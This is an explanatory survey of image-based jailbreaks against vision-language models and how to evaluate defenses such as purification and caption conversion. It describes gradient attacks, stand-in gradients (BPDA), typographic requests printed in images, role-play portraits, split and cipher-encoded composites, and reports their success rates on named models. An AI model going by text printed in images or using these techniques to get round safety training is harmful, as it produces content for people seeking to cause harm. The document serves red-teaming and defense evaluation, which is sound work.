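# Testing multimodal jailbreak defenses with semantic and search-based attacks when gradients fail

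## How image jailbreaks and the defenses against them work

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots that can discuss a photograph or read a scanned form run on such models. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give content it should have refused. Attackers can use images as well as text to do this, and researchers have published many image-based jailbreaks and defenses against them.

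Some of these defenses clean the image or replace it with a written description before the model answers. This often prevents attackers from using the gradient to calculate how to change the image's pixels. Testing such a defense only with images tuned this way cannot show whether it also stops attacks that don't use gradients.

### From pixels to tokens

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (Yang, Stice and colleagues, *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, 2025). The language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an embedding. The vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers too, and the projector converts those into the format of token embeddings. The language model then processes the picture as if it were extra words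 alongside the user's question. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes much the same arrangement of encoder and language model as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), so the basic design has lasted.

Developers usually build a multimodal model from a language model already safety-trained on text alone. They train the projector on captioned images until the language model produces the right captions, then tune the system to follow instructions about images. Unless they add examples of refusals involving images, this training doesn't teach the model to refuse a harmful request that accompanies an image or appears inside one.

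Adding an image to a harmful request can make a model much less likely to refuse. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, gave five models harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that wasn't needed to answer it. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture, while all five came close to 100% without it. Even a blank image can weaken refusals. When Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MMJ-Bench*, added one to text requests on six open models, the average share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 29.2% to 44.5% under one judging method and from 22.6% to 39.9% under another. The effect varied widely by model. Under the first method, one version of MiniGPT-4 went from 39% to 74%, while Qwen-VL became slightly safer.

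Gou and colleagues suspect a distribution shift, in which image embeddings differ from the inputs used in the language model's safety training. Yang and colleagues measured the gap between image and text embeddings in several open models and found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the gap and the rate of unsafe answers. So few models are thin support for a correlation, but they also trained models to have a smaller gap, and the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5 fell by up to 16.3%, which makes a causal link more believable. According to *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), later failure analyses found that the projector places images outside the region where the language model's safety mechanism activates. Safety fine-tuning can restore the lost refusals, so the weakness is not built into the design.

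The problem persists. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models and concluded that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful intent shown visually. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one kind of disguised request succeeded 40.9% of the time in visual form and 10.7% in an equivalent text form. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) added a safety instruction to LLaVA-CoT, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The instruction cut harmful answers from 55.6% to 0.0% when the request came as text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when it came as an image. The comparison is not quite clean, because in the text condition there was no image and the model ran without its multimodal reasoning mode.

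### Tuning pixels with gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input value. For an image, it gives the direction in which a small change to each color value would raise a score, and how strongly the score would respond. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has about 150,000 of these values.

Developers train a model by using gradients to adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that good answers become more likely. An attacker can leave the weights alone and use gradients to adjust the picture so that a harmful answer becomes more likely. The attacker computes the gradient of that answer's probability back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the probability, and repeats. The result may look like the original photograph with some grain on it.

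This works because every step from the pixels to the model's output probabilities is smooth, so a small change to a pixel changes the probabilities slightly. An attacker who edits text can't make such small changes and has to swap whole tokens. In 2023 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, tuned images made every open vision-language model they tried produce toxic output, with a 100% success rate. The text attacks of the time succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a safety-tuned language model. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, each with a working input already found by brute force. The better of the two text attacks solved only about 11% of these cases, so its failure to find a harmful input was weak evidence that none existed.

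Researchers usually cap how far the pixels may move. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to an image in which a chosen measure of pixel change stays below a fixed limit, written ε (epsilon). A common measure is the largest change to any single value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. Color values normally run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. The cap comes from work on image classifiers, where it was meant to keep changes too small to affect the correct label. A picture of a cat with a little noise added still shows a cat, so a classifier that labels it "dog" is wrong.

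In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) ran the attack on MiniGPT-4 under several limits and checked the answers to 40 harmful instructions by hand. Each figure below is the share of answers that carried out the instruction.

| Image | Attacks on identity groups | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 26.2% | 50.1% |
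| Tuned, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 80.0% |
| Tuned, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 87.3% |
| Tuned, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| Tuned, no limit | 78.5% | 84.0% |

Most of the gain came at the tightest limit on the noise. But such a limit fits jailbreaks poorly, because the person who uploads the picture is often the attacker and has nobody to hide the noise from. Qi and colleagues therefore concluded that the small bounds behind many classifier defenses "no longer apply".

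### Purification and conversion

Purification processes an image to remove adversarial noise while preserving its content. The best-known version, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds random noise to obscure the attacker's pattern, then runs the image through a diffusion model, an image generator that can turn noisy pictures into clean ones.

Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure on their own attack images by measuring how often MiniGPT-4 continued a text prompt in a toxic way. The rate was 34.8% with an ordinary photograph and 67.2% with images tuned at ε = 64/255. Purifying those images lowered the rate to between 30% and 39%, depending on how much noise the purifier added. Results were more mixed for images tuned at ε = 16/255, where the rate was 53.6% before purification and stayed near 49% under two of the three purifier settings. The researchers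 had tuned the images against MiniGPT-4 alone, without the purifier, and warned that an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defense, might do better.

Such an attacker would also have to carry the gradient back through the purifier, which is hard. The original DiffPure takes dozens of denoising steps, and according to *ADBM* (2024), computing the full gradient through all of them runs into memory limits. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the gradient can vanish or explode along the way, and that the purifier's randomness gives a different result on every run. Averaging over many runs deals with the randomness, but *TARO* (2026) points out that some purifiers also contain breaks in the gradient computation, which need a separate fix. These are engineering obstacles, and *ADBM* describes how later researchers obtained DiffPure's full gradient by using more computing time to save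 memory.

Conversion replaces the image with text that describes it before the model answers. Gou and colleagues built a system that does this. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a skier and asks how to hurt people with skis. The model drafts an answer and checks whether it is harmful. If it is, the model writes a caption of the photograph, roughly "a man in a red snowsuit skiing down a slope", and answers again using only the caption and the question. The model refuses this time because it is working as a text-only model.

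Captioning also blocks gradients between the answer and the pixels, because a caption consists of whole words. A slight change to a pixel almost always leaves the caption the same, so the gradient is zero, while a larger change may switch a word abruptly, at which point the gradient is undefined. An attacker could still use gradients to push the captioning step toward particular words, but the noise could then affect the answer only through the caption's readable text.

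Gradients are called broken, masked or obfuscated when a defense makes them absent, random or misleading, so that they no longer guide an attacker. The problem is older than vision-language models, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) made it well known among people who defend image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, warns that masking can make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the number of images that would fool the model, which an attacker may still find in other ways.

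### Threat models and success rates

A threat model specifies what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they have. The 2019 guide treats it as part of the defense, since without one no experiment could show that the defense had failed. For gradients, the attacker's knowledge matters most. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or none and may only be able to send inputs and look at the outputs. Intermediate cases are called gray-box. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it, while users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access and cannot compute its gradients directly.

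Attackers who can't access a model's weights can tune an image on an open model and try it on their target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covered more than 40 open models and found that tuned images broke the models they were tuned on and almost no others. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this to overfitting to a single model and presents a method that transfers strongly, so secret weights now protect a system less well than the earlier result suggested.

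The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer:

attack success rate = requests that drew a harmful answer ÷ all harmful requests tried

A judge decides what counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a language model with written instructions, a trained classifier or a list of forbidden words, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Weng and colleagues scored the same answers with GPT-4 and with a classifier. For an attack that prints the request inside the image, the average success rate was 51.7% under one judge and 25.1% under the other, so rates from different judges are not safely comparable. Word lists make cruder mistakes. In 2023 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, a word list counted an answer as toxic even though the model had sworn and then added that it was kidding. Partial answers cause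 much of the difficulty. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) notes that the success rate depends on telling refusal, partial compliance and harmful completion apart, so it checks its judge against human labels.

### The argument in three steps

The case for testing these defenses more widely runs as follows.

1. A defense removes pixel noise, or blocks the gradients that an attacker would use to tune it.
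2. An attacker is free to use something else.
3. A success rate measured only on pixel noise therefore does not describe that attacker.

An attacker can attack a model without gradients by printing the request in the picture, staging a role-play scene, or trying many inputs and keeping whatever works. A purifier is supposed to preserve what the picture shows, including any legible text.

Carlini and colleagues support the third step in their 2019 guide, where they argue that robustness to norm-bounded noise does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models. They add that a defense that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too. Pixel-noise tests are therefore worth running because they can rule out a defense, even though passing them does not show that it would withstand more realistic attacks.

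According to the same guide, though, the argument applies fully only if a defense's designers claim to stop jailbreaks in general. If they promise protection only against noise below a stated ε, a printed sentence that gets through is useful information about the defense but, in the guide's words, "not a break" of it.

The third step also does not predict that a defense will fail against other attacks, since its protection may carry over. Purification leaves words printed in a picture in the image, but conversion turns them back into text by captioning the picture. The language model learned to refuse requests in text, so there is reason to expect that conversion's protection will sometimes carry over.

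## The 2018 image-classifier defenses and what "adaptive" means

Much of the current advice on testing defenses comes from work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined the defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one said to resist only black-box attackers. The remaining nine supposedly withstood an attacker with full access to the model.

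Seven of the nine defenses relied on broken gradients. The three researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model each defense's designers had chosen. The other two defenses used adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on attacked images until it labels them correctly. Their claims held up. The better of the two still labeled 47% of small photographs correctly when an attacker could change each color value by about 8 steps out of 255.

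### Three ways to break a gradient

The table shows four of the seven defenses. Each accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier still labeled correctly. The rows are not comparable because the designers used different images and limits.

| Defense | What it does to the image | How the gradient breaks | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
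| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | Shattered, random or both | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and borders at random | Random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Shifts the image toward a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

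A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some step in the defense has no useful slope. For example, ten-level thermometer encoding turns a color value of 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1, into six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.67 doesn't change any digits, so the slope is zero. Raising it past 0.7 abruptly flips a zero to a one. Captioning an image breaks the gradient in much the same way, because words also change in jumps.

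Gradients become random when the defense does something different on every run, so a gradient calculated on one run misleads the attacker about the next. The designers of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his co-authors carried one out by averaging the gradient over many random transformations.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. The slope of a whole chain is the product of the slopes of its steps. If each of fifty steps halves the signal, less than a trillionth of it remains. If each step doubles it, the signal grows by a factor of more than a quadrillion. PixelDefend, an early purifier, has such a chain, and its designers thought attacking it end to end was impractical.

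### A stand-in for the broken step

The attacker can recover a usable gradient by replacing the broken step with a smooth one that behaves similarly. Suppose the broken step g cleans the image x and f classifies the result, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the system to get an output, and a backward pass, which works from the output back to the pixels, multiplying slopes along the way. The attacker keeps the real g on the forward pass and uses the smooth replacement only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

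For a purifier the stand-in can be very simple. A purifier is meant to return roughly the picture it received, so g(x) ≈ x, and a function that returns its input unchanged is a fair imitation of it. That function has a slope of 1, which gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, works out which change to the cleaned image would mislead the classifier, and makes that change to the original image. Each step is slightly off, but the errors matter little over many steps. Using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes was much less effective against one defense and failed against another, because the attacker is then attacking a different system.

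The method needs a stand-in that resembles the step it replaces. A caption does not resemble a picture, so the simplest version of the method does not work against a defense that converts images to captions. An attacker would have to build a closer stand-in or give up on gradients.

Defense-GAN, the partly broken defense, replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The researchers found images among the generator's possible outputs that fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defense would have left these images unchanged, but the actual version was imprecise and altered them slightly, which made the attack fail. BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time.

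### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and his co-authors asked that every new defense be tested against an adaptive attack. They define this as an attack in which the attacker designs it after the defense is completely specified, uses knowledge of how the defense works, and is "only restricted by the threat model". The definition does not mention gradients, so someone who learns that a chatbot captions every image, and therefore puts the request where the caption will repeat it, has mounted an adaptive attack without computing any. A standard gradient attack run at its default settings is not adaptive, even with full access to the weights, because it does not use knowledge of how the defense works.

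Carlini and colleagues stress the second point in their 2019 guide. Existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defenses, so there is a good chance they will do poorly against a new one. They tell designers to ask what could defeat their defense and then show that it doesn't.

By 2020 nearly all new classifier defenses came with some form of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and bypassed all of them. Many of the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. The word "adaptive" in a paper is therefore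 weak evidence that a defense was tested well, unless the attack targeted the mechanism the defense relies on.

### Searching inside the limit

Tramèr and colleagues also found that black-box methods, which only need the model's outputs, sometimes worked better than gradient attacks, even when the attacker had the gradients. Some of these methods change the image slightly and estimate the gradient from how the model's confidence changes. Others see only the final label and search along the boundary between one label and another. They are slow, and according to the 2019 guide, it is not unusual for them to need more than 100,000 queries. But they can work when the true gradient is missing, and like gradient attacks, they look for a misleading image within ε of the original.

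Gradient-free attacks are a useful check for gradient masking. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, so gradient attacks should normally succeed more often. Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of masking if the gradient-free attack does better. They recommend comparing the two image by image as well as on average, because an average can hide a group of images on which only the gradient attack fails.

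The designers' results for thermometer encoding showed the symptom. Their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while images tuned on a different model, with no access to the defended one, lowered it to 67%.

The same symptom helped Carlini correct his own mistake. One of the six defenses in the 2018 list switches off neurons at random, and he had re-implemented it without the step that averages over several runs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the 2018 attack did not work on the correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's target label less than half the time, while images tuned on the undefended model did so 70% of the time. They therefore used the undefended model's gradients as the stand-in, which cut the defense's accuracy to 0.1%. This new attack confirmed the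 2018 conclusion about the defense, although the original evidence for it was faulty.

Passing the check proves less than failing it. Athalye and his co-authors had listed five signs of broken gradients:

- one-step attacks beat attacks that take many steps
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones
- attacks with no limit on the noise still fail sometimes
- random sampling finds misleading images
- a looser limit does not help the attacker

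They warned that the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample, a defense that adds noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. In adversarially trained networks at ε = 4/255, one version of the noise raised accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged over the noise, accuracy was 44.5%, lower than for the network without noise. Randomness also hampers the gradient-free attacks of that period, so both kinds of attack may fail on a randomized defense even if it isn't robust.

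### Leaving the limit

Every attack so far keeps the altered image within ε of the original. An attacker can also ignore ε, for instance by printing a sentence across the picture. This tests a different claim from gradient-free search, though people easily confuse them because neither needs a gradient.

Take a plain white image and a limit of ε = 16/255. White has a color value of 255 and black has a value of 0. Under the limit, a white pixel can fall no lower than 239, which is a gray that most people would struggle to tell from white. Printing black text moves each pixel under the letters by the full 255 steps:

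‖x′ − x‖∞ = 255/255 = 1, whereas ε = 16/255 ≈ 0.063

That is about sixteen times the limit. This measure takes the largest change to any single value, so even one black dot would exceed the limit. A defense could come with a correct mathematical proof that no change within ε to the white image can produce a harmful answer, but the proof would not cover the image with the text on it.

If a search within the ε limit beats the gradient attack, the gradient test was faulty and the defense's claim about ε is probably false. The 2019 warning sign applies only when both attacks are held to the same limit, so it doesn't apply when printed text beats pixel noise. In that case, the gradients may be fine and the claim about ε may be true. A high success rate for printed text is therefore not evidence of gradient masking, though it may be a much more serious problem for whoever runs the chatbot.

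A defense that holds within its stated limit can still fail outside it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested a defense for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3, on a scale where black to white is 1. They altered only the background, with no cap on the size of the change, and left the digit plainly readable. The defense failed on every image. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to succeed.

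### Whether attackers behave like the threat model

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could harm only with changes too small for anyone to notice, and found no compelling case. People who pirate a boxing match will crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it also remained unclear how the bounded threat model, which limits the size of an attacker's changes, applied to deployed vision systems.

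*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a related complaint about gradients, based on a study of a commercial system that detects phishing pages from screenshots. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool it. The tricks were simple. In 25 pages the attacker had restyled the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, and 20 used cropping. The researchers concluded that these tactics were unlikely to come from gradients, but admitted that only the attackers could know for certain. The sample is also limited to pages the detector marked as uncertain, so it would miss a page tuned well enough to make the detector confident.

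Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI products before others do, came to a similar view. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods and sometimes better. One vision-language model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the testers overlaid the same kind of instructions on an image. The paper gives no success rates for this attack, and what professional testers do is only indirect evidence of what criminals do.

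*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim about real attackers, reporting no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. But nobody has a reliable way to recognize a gradient attack from its traces, so a lack of recorded cases doesn't show that there were none. Attackers also tend to choose the easiest method that works. If a defense stopped printed text and role-play, they might decide that tuning pixels is worth the effort, especially against open models, where they can compute the gradients directly.

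The best reason to keep the bounded test is that it is a search for the worst result over a precisely defined set of images. Two teams that use the same ε and data can compare their defenses, and a third can show that either team is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness within such a limit a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition for classifiers. They also explain that jailbreak research has no equivalent test because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the input was. Attackers can therefore use any image, and researchers have no agreed set to search.

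Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce the bounded problem as a toy version of the real one, hoping its solutions would generalize. In the 2018 paper, he still defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might later help security. The same paper reports that the best solutions so far had mostly optimized the metric itself and did not seem to carry over to other threat models. That finding was about classifiers trained to resist noise, and purifiers and captioners work differently.

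## Images whose content carries the request

An attacker who ignores the perturbation limit ε can put a harmful request into what the picture shows. A person can usually understand such a picture, unlike tuned noise. A purifier that works properly preserves the picture's content, including the request. The effect of converting the picture to text depends on which parts of it the caption includes.

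### Text drawn in the image

The simplest method is to print the request in the image and pair it with harmless typed text. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tried this in *FigStep* on six open models with 500 harmful questions. They made five attempts per question, read the answers themselves, and counted a success if any of the five answers was harmful. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for typed questions.

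The gain seems to have had different causes on different models. One version of MiniGPT-4, built on a language model with strict safety training, went from 23.8% to 82.6%, which suggests that the picture got around that training. CogVLM went from 8.2% to 87.0%, but it had mostly misunderstood the typed questions, for instance replying that the image didn't mention any such method, and had seldom refused them.

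In a smaller test with 50 questions and three models, printing the original question in an image and asking the model to answer it worked 0%, 4% and 26% of the time. The full attack, which also rewords the request and presents the task differently, worked 82% to 92% of the time. The same reworded requests typed as text worked 0% to 60% of the time, so the attack needed both the image and the wording to reach its full success rate. An AI judge put the full attack's success rate lower, at 64% to 72%.

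Newer models resist this attack better, though unevenly. In 2026 Azulay and colleagues tested it on six frontier models with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and an attack counted as successful if any of five tries drew a full, usable answer. FigStep's success rate was 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B and 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 3.8% to 11.3% on the other four. The average, 21.7%, isn't directly comparable with the 82.5% from 2023 because the requests and judges were different.

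On some recent models, a jailbreak prompt succeeds less often as an image than as typed text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent four models 1,000 prompts that already contained text jailbreaks, both as text and as images, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Even at the most effective text size, the success rate fell from 35.6% with text to 7.7% with images on GPT-4o, and from 46.6% to 21.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell less on Mistral-Large-3, from 85.0% to 75.5%, and hardly changed on Qwen3-VL-4B.

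The choice of prompts explains part of this. Nearly a quarter contained character strings tuned with gradients to work as text tokens. On GPT-4o, the success rate of these prompts fell from 76.4% to 4.9% in image form. But ordinary written jailbreaks also became less effective, with their success rate on Claude falling from 42.8% to 21.0%. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) also found a lower success rate for multimodal prompts on GPT-4o, an estimated 2.1% compared with 19.1% for text-only prompts.

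Requests printed in an image are a problem for purifiers if they sometimes succeed and stay legible after cleaning, even if typed requests succeed more often.

 

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that adding random noise to the images barely changed the attack's success rate, which went from 74.5% to 74.4% on Mistral and from 18.0% to 16.6% on Claude. Heavy blur cut the rate to 26.7% on Mistral and 0.7% on Claude. Cleaning that makes text unreadable can therefore block many of these attacks, but it also makes the text unreadable in receipts, road signs and other images that honest users upload.

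A caption that quotes the printed words should help when the request is plain. If the words contain a jailbreak that works better as text, an exact transcription could make the jailbreak more effective. For the prompts above, it would move GPT-4o from the 7.7% condition toward the 35.6% one. A vague caption, such as "a page with some writing on it", leaves out both the jailbreak and the content.

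### A character for the model to play

*Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines a printed request with a portrait and short description of a villainous character in an image. The typed text, harmless by itself, asks the model to answer as that character, which gives the model a pretext for answering the printed request.

The researchers tested four open models on 400 requests from RedTeam-2K, and those four plus Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision on 320 requests from HarmBench. One language model judged whether each answer was harmful and another whether it was relevant to the request. The attack succeeded 28% to 38% of the time on RedTeam-2K and 30% to 42% on HarmBench. On RedTeam-2K, a printed request without any character succeeded 6.5% to 13% of the time.

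To find out how much the picture contributed, the researchers also typed the role-play as text and attached a blank image. On RedTeam-2K, this barely changed the rate of harmful answers for two of the four models. OmniLMM's rate fell from 28.5% to 28.25%, and InternVL's from 28.25% to 27.5%. Qwen-VL's rate fell from 29.5% to 2.5%, so the attack on that model depended almost entirely on the picture.

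Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much of the attack a caption would preserve. They removed the portrait but left the printed description and request, as a caption would if it copied the words and ignored the face. Success rates fell from 28% to 38% down to 19% to 28%. The portrait mattered most on InternVL, where replacing it with one of a harmless-looking person cut the rate from 28.25% to 9.75%. A purifier that leaves the face recognizable and the words legible would preserve both the portrait's effect and the text's. Captioning can't be relied on to remove them either. In the same paper, the caption-based defense of Gou and colleagues lowered success only modestly.

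Each team found its own attack stronger. Ma and colleagues measured FigStep at 15% to 22% on RedTeam-2K, below their own Visual-RolePlay on every model. In an updated version of their paper, Gong and colleagues tested both attacks on MiniGPT-4 with 150 questions on three topics, and Visual-RolePlay scored 2% to 14% while FigStep scored 38% to 86%. Ma and colleagues warn that role-play fails on models too weak to follow the instructions, which may explain the reversal. Stopping one of these attacks does not show that a defense stops the other.

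Role-play still works on recent models, at least when it is printed in an image. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests into images as somewhat blurry text, with and without a role-play story around them. The story raised the attack success rate from 11.7% to 67.4% on Qwen3-VL and from 9.2% to 47.1% on ByteDance's Doubao. With typed text, it raised the rate from 0% to 31.4% on Qwen3-VL and from 0% to 17.3% on Doubao, so a faithful caption of the image would keep some of the story's effect.

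### Harmless parts that are harmful together

The question "How much of this should I give him?" is innocent beside a photograph of dog food but alarming beside one of antifreeze. A filter that checks the text and the image separately would flag neither. *COMIC* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this by spreading the meaning across text and image, or across the frames of a video. It attributes them all to models working out what "this" refers to without checking whether it is safe to act on.

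In an early test on GPT-4V, which OpenAI had equipped with a tool for detecting harmful text in images, FigStep succeeded on 34% of 50 questions. The rate rose to 70% when Gong and colleagues split the key words into meaningless fragments across several pictures.

Azulay and colleagues (2026) test four subtler kinds of composite. A visual cipher replaces the words of a request with symbols and supplies a key. Two other attacks replace a harmful object or word with a harmless one, and the context reveals the original. The fourth uses picture riddles whose answers are the forbidden ideas. The researchers also built a text version of each attack for comparison. The table gives success rates in percent, with several tries allowed, for the text version first and the picture version second.

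| Model | Cipher | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | not given / 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
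| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |

The gap between the cipher's picture and text versions on Claude Haiku 4.5 is by far the largest in its column. It depends partly on the number of tries, since a single attempt gave 15.1% against 4.4%. It also varies by subject. For cybercrime the rates were 72.7% and 6.1%, while for misinformation both were 33.3%. Across the table, the picture beat the text version in 11 of 23 comparisons, so the study doesn't show that pictures are generally the better attack.

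A purifier would probably leave the symbols, objects and scenes intact. The text versions give a rough idea of what a very good caption might do, although the researchers didn't write them as captions. Converting the images to text might help Claude a great deal against the cipher but help Gemini 3 Flash very little. Riddles worked better as text than as images on all five models with results for both, so an accurate caption could help the attacker.

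Ordinary captions also leave things out, because someone describing a photograph without knowing the question can't tell which details will matter. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) measured the effect on 46 pairs of requests, one safe and one unsafe, whose safety was meant to depend on the image. Four models judged 26, 21, 19 and 9 pairs correctly with the image, and 29, 27, 16 and 6 with a caption instead. The caption helped the two better models and hurt the other two. All four did worse when given neither the image nor a caption.

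Some tests of composites don't require the model to combine image and text. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examined a benchmark that pairs the same photographs with harmless and harmful questions. A simple classifier given a blank gray image in place of each photograph still separated the two kinds of question with a score above 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A defense could therefore do well on such a benchmark using only the questions.

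Screening inputs is difficult even for strong models. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested detectors on sets of images that are individually harmless but harmful together. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71.4% of the harmful sets, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 64.1%, and GPT-5.4 caught 58.5%. Four commercial moderation services caught 10% to 30%. Checking the answer may be easier, because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful content in plain language. Azulay and colleagues found that a small guard model, a separate classifier that reads only the output, flagged most of the harmful answers their visual cipher produced.

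### The same request in different forms

These attacks change how a request reaches the model but keep its meaning much the same. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) study this kind of change in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. They define safety as generalizing across forms if a safe answer to one version of a request guarantees a safe answer to every version with the same meaning.

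Researchers wrote 500 harmful instructions and presented each one as typed text, as one image of the text, and as several images that each contained part of the text. Six commercial models answered in three runs. A GPT-4 model rated the answers from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT scoring guide, and any score above 0 counted as a success. This is a much lower bar than that of Azulay and colleagues, who required a full, usable answer.

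None of the six models was equally safe against all three forms of request, so a test that uses only one form can easily miss a model's weak point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 1% of the typed requests, 0% of the single images and 25% of the split ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash was weakest against single images, at 72%, compared with 3% for text and 30% for split images. GPT-4o mini was weaker against text, at 9%, than against single images (3%) or split ones (2%), though a cipher based on colors raised its rate to 46%.

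The same study tested a defense similar to conversion, in which GPT-4o first rewrites the whole input, including images, as a plain English instruction that states its core intent. If the model refuses the rewritten version, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input. Against the two strongest image attacks, the success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. Unlike a caption, the rewrite draws on both the user's text and the image, so it can reassemble a split request.

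### When a model can't read the picture

A model may look safe only because it can't understand a picture well enough to carry out the request in it. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish such a model from one that understands the picture, recognizes the request and refuses.

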